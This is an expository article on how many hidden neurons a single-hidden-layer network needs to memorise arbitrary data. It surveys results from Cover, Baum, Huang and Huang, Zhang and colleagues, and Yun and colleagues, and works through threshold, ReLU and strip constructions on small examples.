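# How many neurons a single-hidden-layer network needs to memorise arbitrary data

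## The question and the terms needed to state it

A neural network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of simple non-linear functions, its neurons. With enough neurons, it can output exactly the given label for every input in any finite data set, even if the labels are random. Researchers call this memorising, fitting or interpolating the data, and since the 1960s they have been working out how many neurons it takes.

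Given N distinct points x_1, …, x_N in d-dimensional space, what is the smallest number m of hidden neurons such that, for every assignment of labels y_1, …, y_N, some setting of the weights makes the network output y_i at x_i for all i? In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) call the network size needed for this the memorisation capacity.

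The weights are chosen after the labels, so a network may use different weights for each labelling. There must be enough neurons for the worst labelling, but a particular one may need far fewer. If a flat boundary separates two classes of points, for example, a single neuron can tell them apart however many points there are. The question is whether suitable weights exist, and whether training would find them is a separate problem. Huang and Huang (1991), in *Bounds on the Number of Hidden Neurons in Multilayer Perceptrons*, treated the existence question as one about what a network can do, independently of any learning algorithm.

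### The network and its activations

A single-hidden-layer network is a function of the form

f(x) = c + Σ a_j φ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to m.

Neuron j takes the inner product of the input with its weight vector w_j, adds a bias b_j, and applies a fixed function φ, called the activation. The output layer multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight a_j, sums the products, and adds a constant c. Some papers call this a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. Some papers, including *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020), omit c. One extra neuron with w_j = 0 can supply the constant, so published counts of N − 1 and N often differ only in whether the network includes c.

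Three kinds of activation matter here. The threshold activation outputs 1 if its input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The points where w_j·x + b_j = 0 form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and a threshold neuron's output depends only on which side of it a point lies. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs max(0, t) for input t. A ReLU neuron's output is zero on one side of the hyperplane and proportional to the distance from it on the other, so it can carry more information than the single bit from a threshold neuron.

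*Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* (Sontag, 1990) defines a sigmoid as a function that tends to two different limits at plus and minus infinity and has a non-zero slope somewhere. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and the hyperbolic tangent are the usual examples. The threshold activation has two different limits but fails the slope condition. A sigmoid with very large weights approximates a threshold, so many constructions that use thresholds also work with sigmoids.

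### Fitting as a system of linear equations

Fix the hidden weights w_j and b_j for a moment. Each neuron then has a definite output on each data point, and these outputs fill a table with N rows and m columns, the hidden matrix H, whose entry (i, j) is φ(w_j·x_i + b_j). The network fits the data exactly when

c + Σ H_ij a_j = y_i for every i.

These are N linear equations in m + 1 unknowns (the output weights and the constant). They have a solution for every choice of labels if and only if H, with a column of ones added, has rank N. That requires at least N − 1 neurons. Huang and Huang chose hidden weights that make the enlarged matrix triangular, then solved for the output weights.

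Sartori and Antsaklis (1991), in *A Simple Method to Derive Bounds on the Size and to Train*, based their whole argument on the rank condition and added that almost any hidden weights satisfy it. That claim is too strong for threshold neurons. A small change to a threshold neuron's weights usually changes none of its outputs on the data, so if one choice of weights fails the condition, a whole region of weights around it usually fails too.

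A network can sometimes fit data with fewer neurons than data points. For example, two threshold neurons can fit the four corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), with labels 0, 1, 1, 0. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, and no single line separates its two classes. The first neuron outputs 1 when the coordinates sum to at least 0.5, and the second when they sum to at least 1.5. The rows of the hidden matrix are then (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (1,1), and the output weights 1 and −1 with c = 0 give the correct labels.

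The second and third rows are identical, so with these hidden weights, no output weights can give (1,0) and (0,1) different labels. Labelling those two corners differently requires moving the lines, and some placement of two lines works for each of the 16 ways to label the corners with 0 and 1. Every neuron count below N − 1 in this subject depends on choosing the hidden weights after seeing the labels.

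### Binary or real labels, neurons or parameters

A dichotomy is a division of the points into two classes, and N points have 2^N of them. Much of the older work covers only dichotomies. Sontag counts a dichotomy as realised when f is positive on one class and negative on the other, which is weaker than requiring f to output the exact labels. Fitting real labels is harder still, at least for threshold neurons. Suppose the four corners of the square have the labels 0, 1, 2 and 4. Two threshold neurons can produce only the values c, c + a_1, c + a_2 and c + a_1 + a_2, so four different labels would have to split into two pairs with equal sums, and 0, 1, 2 and 4 cannot be split that way. These four points need three threshold neurons for real labels but only two for binary labels.

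The number of neurons also differs from the number of parameters. Each neuron has d input weights, a bias and an output weight, so m neurons have m(d + 2) parameters, and c adds one more. A network with N neurons can therefore have around Nd parameters, and one with N/d neurons can have around N. Since N arbitrary real labels are N independent numbers, Bubeck and colleagues use parameter counting to argue that on the order of N/d neurons is clearly optimal.

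Neurons can share weights, however, so a network can have many neurons but relatively few parameters. Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, describe a 2017 ReLU construction by Zhang and colleagues that uses N neurons but only 2N + d parameters, made up of one weight vector shared by all the neurons, N biases and N output weights. If N is at least d, this parameter count is within a constant factor of that of a network with N/d neurons and no shared weights.

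### General position

Points in d-dimensional space are in general position if no hyperplane contains more than d of them. In the plane, this means no three points lie on a line, so the corners of a square are in general position but the points of a three-by-three grid are not. In three dimensions, it means no four points lie on a plane, which rules out the corners of a cube because each face contains four. The condition matters because it lets a hyperplane pass through any d of the points and miss all the others.

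Some authors define the term by linear independence. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, requires every d of the N vectors to be linearly independent, which suits hyperplanes through the origin. The points (1,1) and (2,2) fail this definition, though they satisfy the hyperplane definition, which in the plane only forbids three points on a line. Appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every point turns the hyperplane definition in d dimensions into Cover's definition in d + 1 dimensions. Cover also observed that randomly drawn points satisfy such a condition with probability one exactly when every separating surface of the relevant kind has probability zero.

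### Every point set, almost every point set, or some point set

A neuron count means little until one knows which point sets it covers. Sontag distinguished three standards. Take a family of functions, such as all networks with m neurons of a given type, and say that it shatters a point set if it realises every dichotomy of that set. One can then look for the largest N such that the family shatters

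- every set of N points;
- almost every set of N points, meaning that an arbitrarily small shift of the points turns any set into one that the family shatters;
- at least one set of N points. This number is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory.

Each number in the list is at least as large as the one before it. Sontag's example is the family of straight lines in the plane. Lines realise every dichotomy of any two points. They shatter any three points unless the three are collinear, in which case no line separates the middle point from the outer two. They never shatter four points, so the numbers are 2, 3 and 3.

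The gap is far wider for threshold networks. Sontag's theorem gives m + 1 as the largest N for which m threshold neurons can shatter every set of N points. This limit does not depend on the dimension, because the points may all lie on one line, where extra dimensions do not help. For almost every set, Sontag cites a lower bound of 2d⌊m/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. In 100 dimensions, ten threshold neurons can therefore shatter every set of 11 points and almost every set of 1,000.

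The distinction also affects how strong a lower bound is. A network too small to shatter even one set of N points cannot memorise every such set, so an upper limit on the VC dimension gives a minimum size. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, call this bound relatively weak because it uses only the existence of one shattered set. They cite Sontag's 1997 result that a network needs a number of parameters at least proportional to N to shatter every set of N points.

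The two demands differ for networks with many layers. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that a ReLU network with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can fit any N points separated by a minimum distance. This matches the VC bound, but Sontag's result rules out so few parameters for unrestricted points.

### From the 1960s to ReLU networks

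The first counting results concerned a single threshold neuron. Cover's 1964 report, written at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force, counted the dichotomies that a hyperplane through the origin can realise on N points in general position. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this count by adding one point at a time. For hyperplanes that need not pass through the origin, the count is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "N − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to d. For the four corners of the square, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 dichotomies, and the other two are XOR and its reverse. Cover also found that a threshold neuron can separate about two random patterns per adjustable weight before its chance of success falls to one half. This figure applies to a typical labelling, whereas memorisation requires fitting every labelling.

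Results on networks with a hidden layer date from about the same time. Sartori and Antsaklis credit Nils Nilsson's 1965 work with showing that N − 1 threshold neurons suffice for N points in general position with binary labels. Eric Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) reduced the number to N/d, rounded up, under the same two conditions, and gave dichotomies that no smaller network of this kind can realise.

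In 1991 Huang and Huang dropped both conditions and proved that N − 1 threshold neurons fit any real labels on any distinct points. Sartori and Antsaklis reached the same count from the rank condition a few months later. In 1998 Guang-Bin Huang (a different Huang) and Haroon Babri extended the one-neuron-per-point result to a wide class of bounded non-linear activations. Reed and Marks's 1999 textbook, *Neural Smithing*, presented N − 1 as obvious but warned that a network built this way "generalizes very badly", meaning that it does poorly on new inputs.

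Interest revived after 2017, when Zhang and colleagues observed that popular image-recognition networks easily fit their training data even with random labels. By then ReLU had become the common activation, so the old neuron counts needed new proofs. In 2019, Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved that Baum's N/d also holds for ReLU networks with binary labels. A year later, Bubeck and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary real labels, using four times as many neurons.

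### The two headline counts

Nearly all of these results put the number of neurons near one of two values. It is N if the points are merely distinct, and N/d, up to a small constant factor, if they are in general position. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, these values are 10,000 and 100 neurons. If no neurons share weights, the networks have about a million and about 10,000 parameters respectively. In the table, ⌈N/d⌉ means N/d rounded up.

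| Points | Labels | Activation | Neurons that suffice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distinct points | Real | Threshold | N − 1 | Huang and Huang |
| Any distinct points | Real | Bounded, non-linear, with a limit on at least one side | N | Huang and Babri, 1998 |
| Any distinct points | Real | ReLU | N | Zhang and colleagues, 2017 |
| Any distinct points | Real | Anything but a polynomial | N | Bubeck and colleagues |
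| General position | Binary | Threshold | ⌈N/d⌉ | Baum, *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* |
| General position | Real | ReLU | 4⌈N/d⌉ | Bubeck and colleagues |

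## Fitting any data with one neuron per point: threshold and ReLU units

The larger of the two counts, about one neuron per data point, has a short proof. A suitable projection maps N distinct points to N distinct numbers on a line. The network then needs only one neuron for each place where the label changes along that line.

### Projecting the points onto a line

The method gives each point x_i in d-dimensional space a projection s_i = u·x_i, where the vector u is chosen so that all N projections differ. Two points x_i and x_j share a projection exactly when u·(x_i − x_j) = 0. Because the points are distinct, the vectors u that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane through the origin. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of points, so the unsuitable vectors fill at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes. Together these hyperplanes have zero volume, so a suitable u exists, and a random u, drawn from a Gaussian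 distribution for example, is suitable with probability one.

One can also find u without randomness by trying vectors of the form (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)). For each pair of points, u·(x_i − x_j) = 0 is a polynomial equation in t with at most d − 1 solutions, so only finitely many values of t fail. For the corners of the square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the vector (1, t) fails only when t is −1, 0 or 1. Taking t = 2 gives u = (1,2) and the projections 0, 1, 2 and 3.

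Now number the points in order of their projections, so that s_1 < s_2 < … < s_N, and place a threshold θ_j between each s_j and s_(j+1). Neuron j outputs 1 if u·x ≥ θ_j and 0 otherwise. On point x_i, the first i − 1 neurons output 1 and the rest output 0. Set c = y_1 and a_j = y_(j+1) − y_j, so that each neuron adds the difference between two neighbouring labels. The output at x_i is then

y_1 + (y_2 − y_1) + … + (y_i − y_(i−1)) = y_i.

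Fitting N points this way takes N − 1 threshold neurons and an output constant, and the labels can be any real numbers. For example, if the four corners have the labels 5, −1, 2 and 0, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, then the constant is 5 and the output weights are −6, 3 and −2.

| Point | Projection | Neuron outputs | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
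| (0,1) | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 5 − 6 + 3 = 2 |
| (1,1) | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 5 − 6 + 3 − 2 = 0 |

The ReLU version uses ramps instead of steps. Neuron j outputs max(0, u·x − s_j), which is zero up to the hinge at s_j and rises with slope 1 after it. Along the line, the network's graph joins neighbouring labels with straight segments, and each output weight is the change in slope at a hinge. In the example the three segments have slopes −6, 3 and −2. The hinges are at 0, 1 and 2, and the output weights are −6, 3 − (−6) = 9 and −2 − 3 = −5. Writing s for u·x, the network is

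f(x) = 5 − 6 max(0, s) + 9 max(0, s − 1) − 5 max(0, s − 2).

At s = 3 this gives 5 − 18 + 18 − 5 = 0, as required.

The proof assumes only that the points are distinct, which is necessary because no function can give one point two labels. Assuming general position would not help this proof, because the hyperplanes only have to separate neighbours in the ordering. The points may all lie on one line.

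However, the projections may lie very close together. Yang and Yang use a lemma from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir which shows that if N points in the d-dimensional unit ball are at least δ apart, some projection, suitably rescaled, puts them between 0 and R = 10N²√(πd)/δ with gaps of at least 2. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions that are at least 0.1 apart, R is about 1.8 × 10¹¹, so the guaranteed gap is only about 10⁻¹¹ of the range. Yang and Yang's own networks have many layers, but they also begin by projecting the data onto a line.

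### Cutting off one extreme point at a time

Huang and Huang reached N − 1 threshold neurons without using the same direction for every neuron. They began with the point x_1 farthest from the origin, at distance r. The sphere of radius r around the origin contains all the points, and the hyperplane tangent to the sphere at x_1 has every other point strictly on one side. Moving this hyperplane slightly inwards separates x_1 from all the others.

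The size of the move depends on δ, the smallest distance between two points. Measured along the direction of x_1, x_1 lies at r and every other point lies at r − δ²/(2r) or less. Huang and Huang put the threshold halfway between these two values, at r − δ²/(4r). They then removed x_1 and repeated this with the remaining points until one was left.

Neuron j outputs 1 on x_j, 0 on every later point, and either value on earlier points. With the column of ones for c added, the hidden matrix therefore has ones on its diagonal and zeros below it. Its determinant is 1, so it is invertible and the equations have a solution for any labels. The last point activates no neuron, so c must equal its label. The point before it activates only the last neuron, which determines that neuron's output weight. The remaining weights can be found in the same way, working back to x_1.

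For the square, take the corners in the order (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0). The first neuron outputs 1 when the two coordinates sum to at least 1.75, the second when the first coordinate is at least 0.75, and the third when the second coordinate is at least 0.75. The rows of the enlarged hidden matrix are

- (1, 1, 1, 1) for the point (1,1),
- (0, 1, 0, 1) for (1,0),
- (0, 0, 1, 1) for (0,1),
- (0, 0, 0, 1) for (0,0).

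With the same labels as before, the last row gives c = 5. The third gives an output weight of 2 − 5 = −3, the second gives −1 − 5 = −6, and the first gives 0 − 5 + 6 + 3 = 4.

The projection method is the special case in which all the hyperplanes are parallel and the point with the largest projection is separated from the rest first. Because the neurons share one weight vector, it uses fewer parameters. The square needs 9, compared with 13 when the three neurons have separate weight vectors.

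Huang and Huang gave a simpler network for inputs made up of zeros and ones. These inputs are corners of a cube, so a single hyperplane can separate any one of them from the rest. The neuron for a given corner has weight 1 on the coordinates where the corner has a 1 and weight −1 on the others. Its threshold is half a unit below the corner's number of ones. Each neuron then outputs 1 on just one data point, and its output weight is the difference between that point's label and the label of the one point without a neuron. Adding a data point requires one new neuron and no change to the existing ones. Among arbitrary inputs, no hyperplane can isolate a point that others surround, so the general proof removes the outer points first.

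Some labelled sets need this many threshold neurons, for example points on a line where neighbours always have different labels.

### One hidden layer for every labelling

In all these constructions, the hidden weights depend only on the points, so the same N − 1 hidden neurons can fit every labelling, and only the output weights need to change.

Huang and Huang used this to extend their theorem to vector labels. If each label is a list of k numbers, the network needs k outputs, each with its own output weights and constant, but no more hidden neurons. For example, if the four corners of the square also have second labels in the XOR pattern 0, 1, 1, 0, the thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 still work, and the second output has constant 0 and output weights 1, 0 and −1.

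Huang and Huang noted that with this many neurons one can assign the weights directly, and that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, is necessary only with fewer neurons. They also cited simulations in which N − 1 appeared to be the best number of hidden neurons for learning binary functions efficiently.

### Choosing the hidden weights at random

Sartori and Antsaklis claimed that almost any hidden weights will work. They reasoned that if the hidden layer need not depend on the labels, it might not need to depend much on the points either. They argued that the determinant of the enlarged hidden matrix is zero only on a hyperplane in the space of weights, which a random choice would almost certainly miss.

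Threshold neurons instead fail for whole regions of weights, and these regions can be large. In the square example, with the direction fixed at (1,2) and three thresholds drawn uniformly between 0 and 3, the network can fit every labelling only if one threshold falls in each of the three gaps between projections. This has probability 3!/3³, or 2/9. With 11 equally spaced projections and ten random thresholds, the probability is 10!/10¹⁰, about 1 in 2,800.

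Sartori and Antsaklis tested the claim on three small problems using hyperbolic tangent hidden neurons. In the first, they drew the weights of 27 neurons uniformly between −1 and 1 and fitted 28 images of letters on a four-by-four grid exactly. In the others, they used 63 neurons to classify 64 points as inside or outside a circle, and seven neurons to fit eight samples of a sine wave. The tests support the claim for a smooth activation but provide no evidence about threshold neurons.

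*Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) points out that a random-weights argument for sigmoids does not carry over to ReLU, because the flat part of the function can reduce the rank of the matrix of hidden-layer outputs. For example, if all the data lie on the flat side of a neuron's hinge, the neuron outputs zero on every point and contributes nothing to the fit, even after a small change to its weights.

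The claim nevertheless persisted. Huang and Babri (1998), in *Upper bounds on the number of hidden neurons in feedforward networks*, described the use of almost arbitrary hidden weights as well known. Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, built a training method on random hidden weights. Their supporting theorem covers infinitely differentiable activations, which excludes threshold and ReLU. As worded, the theorem is still too broad, because it includes the identity function φ(t) = t, for which the hidden matrix has rank at most d + 1 regardless of the number of neurons. *A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework* (2024) refutes the proofs of two of the method's main statements and gives a data set on which the method fails.

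Part of the idea still works for threshold and ReLU neurons. A random direction gives the data points distinct projections with probability one, but one must then place the thresholds or hinges according to where those projections fall.

### Random labels and the ReLU theorem

The ReLU version of the projection method became widely known through a mainly experimental paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They replaced the labels in standard image data sets with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them without retuning the training settings. On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, a small version of the Inception image-recognition network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve.

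Although the same network could memorise random labels, it scored 85.75% on test images when trained on the true labels, even without the usual measures against overfitting. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Networks could also fit random noise in place of the images, and the fit began to improve sooner than it did with real images and random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggested that noise inputs may be easier to fit because they are farther apart than natural images of the same category.

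These results challenged theories that attribute good test performance to a network's limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels, because the networks could fit such labels. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) later explained why random labels slow the training of single-hidden-layer ReLU networks, and found a data-dependent measure that clearly separates true labels from random ones. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation for deep learning as a whole.

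Alongside their experiments, Zhang and colleagues proved that a single-hidden-layer ReLU network with N neurons and 2N + d weights can exactly fit any real labels on any N distinct points in d dimensions. All the neurons share one weight vector u. The network needs N neurons rather than N − 1 because it has no output constant.

The proof projects the points as before and interleaves the hinges h_j with the projections s_i, so that h_1 < s_1 < h_2 < s_2 < … < h_N < s_N. Entry (i, j) of the hidden matrix is max(0, s_i − h_j). Since s_i is greater than the first i hinges and less than the rest, the entries above the diagonal are zero and the diagonal entries are positive. The matrix is therefore invertible, and the output weights can be solved for in order from the first neuron to the last.

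For the square, with hinges at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the rows of the hidden matrix are

- (0.5, 0, 0, 0),
- (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0),
- (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0),
- (3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5).

The labels 5, −1, 2 and 0 then require output weights of 10, −32, 50 and −60. These are much larger in magnitude than the −6, 9 and −5 in the version with a constant and hinges at the data points.

The output weights can exceed the bound that Zhang and colleagues suggested deriving from the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is the smallest of the differences s_i − h_i. That bound holds for symmetric matrices, but this matrix is triangular. In the example, all four eigenvalues are 0.5. If the matrix were symmetric, the vector of output weights would have a length of at most about 11, but its actual length is about 85.

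The count of 2N + d parameters improved on an earlier construction by Livni and colleagues, which needed on the order of Nd. This count includes the shared vector only once, whereas Yun and colleagues counted every connection in the same network separately and got N(d + 2). Zhang and colleagues also showed that a network with k layers can fit the data with a number of neurons per layer proportional to N/k and a total number of weights still proportional to N + d.

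The theorem does not fully explain the experiments. One network trained on CIFAR10, with a single hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, matched 99.34% of the random labels. The theorem's construction would use 50,000 neurons. Part of the difference is that choosing the right class is easier than outputting an exact number, but the construction also wastes neurons by giving them all the same direction. Each image had 2,352 input values, so N/d was only about 21, and the network had many more neurons than that.

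### Many networks fit the same points

An exact fit to the data doesn't determine a network's output at other inputs. The three threshold networks above each fit the same four labelled corners with three neurons, but at (2,0) the projection network outputs 2, the network that cuts off the farthest points outputs 3, and the network with one neuron per corner outputs −6.

Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, note that a fit with N neurons is generally not unique, and they prove that adding more data points does not remove the ambiguity for ReLU networks. For any finite set of points in two or more dimensions and any m ≥ 2, there are two ReLU networks with m neurons that agree on every point in the set but differ somewhere else, and neither is equivalent to a network with fewer neurons. However, for any one such network, Xia and Xu can construct a finite set of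 points that distinguishes it from every other function that a network with m neurons computes.

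## Baum's construction: N/d threshold neurons for points in general position

The projection method uses parallel hyperplanes, each accounting for a single change of label along a line. A hyperplane in d dimensions can do more, because it can pass through any d points. Baum's construction uses this to memorise binary labels on N points in general position with about N/d threshold neurons.

### A strip around d points at a time

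We call the points with label 1 positive and those with label 0 negative, and assume for now that the positives are the smaller class. As Bubeck and colleagues describe it, Baum's method splits the positives into groups of d, with a smaller last group if any are left over.

The points in each group all lie on some hyperplane u·x = b. Finding u and b means solving d linear equations, one per point, in d + 1 unknowns, so a non-zero solution always exists. General position ensures that a hyperplane through d data points misses all the others. A last group with fewer than d points lies on many hyperplanes, and almost all of them miss the rest of the data.

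At every data point outside the group, u·x − b is therefore non-zero. Let τ be a positive number smaller than the absolute value of u·x − b at each of these points. One neuron outputs 1 when u·x ≥ b − τ, and a second outputs 1 when u·x ≥ b + τ. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 1 between the two parallel hyperplanes and 0 elsewhere. The region between them, called a strip, contains the group's points and no other data points.

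The output layer adds the strips. Each positive point lies in exactly one strip and each negative point in none, so the network outputs 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. If the positives are the larger class, the strips go around the negatives instead, and the network subtracts them from c = 1.

Here is an example with eight points in the plane, written as (x, y). The positives are (0,0), (1,2), (3,1) and (4,4), and the negatives are (1,0), (2,3), (0,3) and (4,1). No three of the eight lie on a line. The line 2x − y = 0 passes through (0,0) and (1,2), and the line 3x − y = 8 passes through (3,1) and (4,4). Taking τ = ½ for both lines gives four neurons, which output 1 when

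- A: 2x − y ≥ −½,
- B: 2x − y ≥ ½,
- C: 3x − y ≥ 7½,
- D: 3x − y ≥ 8½.

The network is f = A − B + C − D.

| Point | Label | 2x − y | 3x − y | A, B, C, D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1,2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (3,1) | 1 | 5 | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (4,4) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2,3) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
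| (0,3) | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (4,1) | 0 | 7 | 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

For eight points, the projection method guarantees a fit with seven neurons. Four parallel thresholds are also enough for this labelling, because the labels change only four times when the points are sorted by 3x − y. That depends on the labelling, whereas four neurons arranged in strips can fit all 256 binary labellings of these points.

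The construction guarantees the correct output only at the data points. Moving the input from (0,0) to (0.3,0) takes it out of the strip, and the output drops from 1 to 0. The two strips cross at (8,16), where the output is 2. Reed and Marks warn that Baum's network may not generalise well, because a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output.

Other authors connect the same strips to the output slightly differently. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) call the method a slicing construction and use neurons that output 1 or −1. Each pair then contributes 2 inside its strip and 0 outside, and an output threshold of 1 separates the classes. Huang and Huang turn the two neurons of each pair to face each other, so that both output 1 inside the strip and exactly one outputs 1 outside it. This allows all the output weights to equal 1. With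 the two strips of the example, the sum is 3 on the positives and 2 on the negatives, so the output threshold is set to 2.5.

### Counting the neurons

The smaller class has at most N/2 points, so it forms at most ⌈N/2d⌉ groups. With two neurons per group, the network has at most 2⌈N/2d⌉ neurons, which is less than N/d + 2. This improves on one neuron per point because each pair covers d points. Each strip needs two neurons, but covering only the smaller class offsets this.

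For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, the smaller class has at most 5,000 points, which form at most 50 groups. With 50 groups, the construction means solving 50 systems of 100 linear equations, and the network has 100 neurons, compared with 9,999 for the projection method. The two neurons in each pair share a weight vector and every output weight is 1 or −1, so there are only 5,100 numbers to set: 50 × 100 hidden-layer weights and 100 thresholds. The projection method requires about 20,000, but it can fit real-valued labels as well as binary ones.

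Published versions of the count differ because of rounding and the output constant.

| Points and dimensions | ⌈N/d⌉ | 2⌊(N − 2)/2d + 1⌋ | N/d + 3, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5, d = 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| N = 6, d = 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| N = 8, d = 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| N = 10,000, d = 100 | 100 | 100 | 103 |

Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* gives a bound of ⌈N/d⌉ neurons. Huang and Huang give 2⌊(N − 2)/2d + 1⌋, the exact number when every group uses a pair of neurons. They explain that it differs slightly from the earlier bound because it has to be even. Bubeck and colleagues give N/d + 3. Their networks have no output constant, so they allow one extra neuron to supply it when positive points outnumber negative ones. Rounding up the number of pairs accounts for the other two.

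Pairs alone reach ⌈N/d⌉ when that number is even. When it is odd, they can use one neuron too many, as with six points in the plane. Two facts that Huang and Huang proved for a related construction make it possible to avoid the extra neuron. First, when the points are in general position, each flat face of their convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains them all) contains exactly d of them, and all the others lie on one side of it. Second, a slight tilt of the hyperplane through a face can put any chosen subset of those d points on the outer side and leave the rest on the inner side.

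One neuron can therefore handle d points, even if they come from both classes. Strips then only have to cover the smaller class among the remaining N − d points. If ⌈N/d⌉ is odd, this takes at most ⌈N/d⌉ − 1 neurons, so the total is at most ⌈N/d⌉.

Removing (4,4) and (4,1) from the example leaves the positive points (0,0), (1,2) and (3,1). Covering these with strips takes two pairs of neurons. But (3,1) and the negative point (2,3) are the ends of an edge of the hull. Rotating the line through them about the edge's midpoint gives x = 2.5, which separates (3,1) from the other five points. One neuron that outputs 1 when x ≥ 2.5 can therefore replace C and D, so the network fits all six points with three neurons, including A and B.

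For five points in the plane, the smaller class has at most two points, so one strip of two neurons is enough, whereas Baum's formula gives ⌈5/2⌉ = 3. Baum's paper describes ⌈N/d⌉ as the smallest possible number, but for some values of N it is one too many. Lower bounds rule out any large improvement.

None of these counts depends on how close together the points are, because closer points only require thinner strips. Rajput and colleagues contrast this with later constructions that use several layers of threshold neurons. Their own construction uses about 1/δ + √N neurons, up to logarithmic factors, for points at least δ apart. It therefore needs more neurons when the points are closer together, but it does not require general position.

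### Where the construction needs general position

Suppose the negative point (2,3) in the example moves to (2,4). It now lies on the line 2x − y = 0 with (0,0) and (1,2). Any strip around that line, however thin, contains all three points, so the network outputs 1 on a negative point. The equations for the hyperplane still have a solution, and the output layer still adds the strips correctly, but the hyperplane no longer misses the rest of the data.

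In this case a different grouping works. The line x − 3y = 0 contains (0,0) and (3,1), the line 2x − 3y = −4 contains (1,2) and (4,4), and neither line contains any other data point. General position makes every grouping work, so there is no need to search for a good one, but the assumption is stronger than necessary. If d + 1 or more points of the same class share a hyperplane that contains no point of the other class, one strip can cover them all, and the network may need fewer neurons.

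Regrouping does not help if all the data lie on one line. Any hyperplane that contains two of the points then contains all of them, so a strip can isolate only one point at a time. If the labels alternate along the line, the smaller class has about N/2 points and the method uses about N neurons, no fewer than the projection method. Rajput and colleagues make the same observation about data on a very low-dimensional hyperplane. Between this case and general position, the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data is what matters. For example, if 10,000 points lie in a plane within 100-dimensional space, with no three on a line, each group can hold only two points, so the method guarantees memorisation with 5,000 neurons rather than 100.

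### Several classes

Strips also work with more than two classes. Suppose there are K classes and the network has one output per class, which should be 1 for points of that class and 0 for all others. Yun and colleagues, who write d_y for K, prove that a single hidden layer can fit any such labels on points in general position with 2N/d + 2K hard-tanh neurons or 4N/d + 4K ReLU-like neurons. The hard-tanh activation equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. A ReLU-like activation has one slope for negative inputs and a larger one for positive inputs, as ReLU does.

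The proof divides each class into groups of d points and finds a hyperplane through each group, as Baum did. These activations are continuous, so each strip becomes a tent, a function that equals 1 on the hyperplane and falls to 0 on both sides. If t is the scaled distance from the hyperplane and H is the hard-tanh function, the tent is

½ H(2t + 1) + ½ H(1 − 2t).

At t = 0 both terms are ½, so the tent equals 1. When t is at least 1 or at most −1, one term is ½ and the other is −½, so the tent equals 0. Yun and colleagues scale the hyperplane's weights so that every data point outside the group has t above 1 or below −1. They then connect the tent only to the output for the group's class.

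A class with N_k points forms ⌈N_k/d⌉ groups, which is less than N_k/d + 1, so the K classes together form fewer than N/d + K groups. Each tent takes two hard-tanh neurons, and each hard-tanh neuron takes two ReLU-like ones, which gives the counts in the theorem.

The ReLU count can be reduced to 3N/d + 3K. A tent has only three corners, so three neurons can produce it as R(t + 1) − 2R(t) + R(t − 1), where R is the ReLU. The same combination, suitably scaled, works for the other ReLU-like activations.

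Yun and colleagues apply their bound to CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values each. If the images are in general position, the bound gives 106 ReLU neurons, compared with the 50,000 that earlier results required. The bound allows for more groups than are needed. The 5,000 training images in each class form two groups, so the ten classes need 20 tents, which take 80 ReLU neurons at four per tent or 60 at three.

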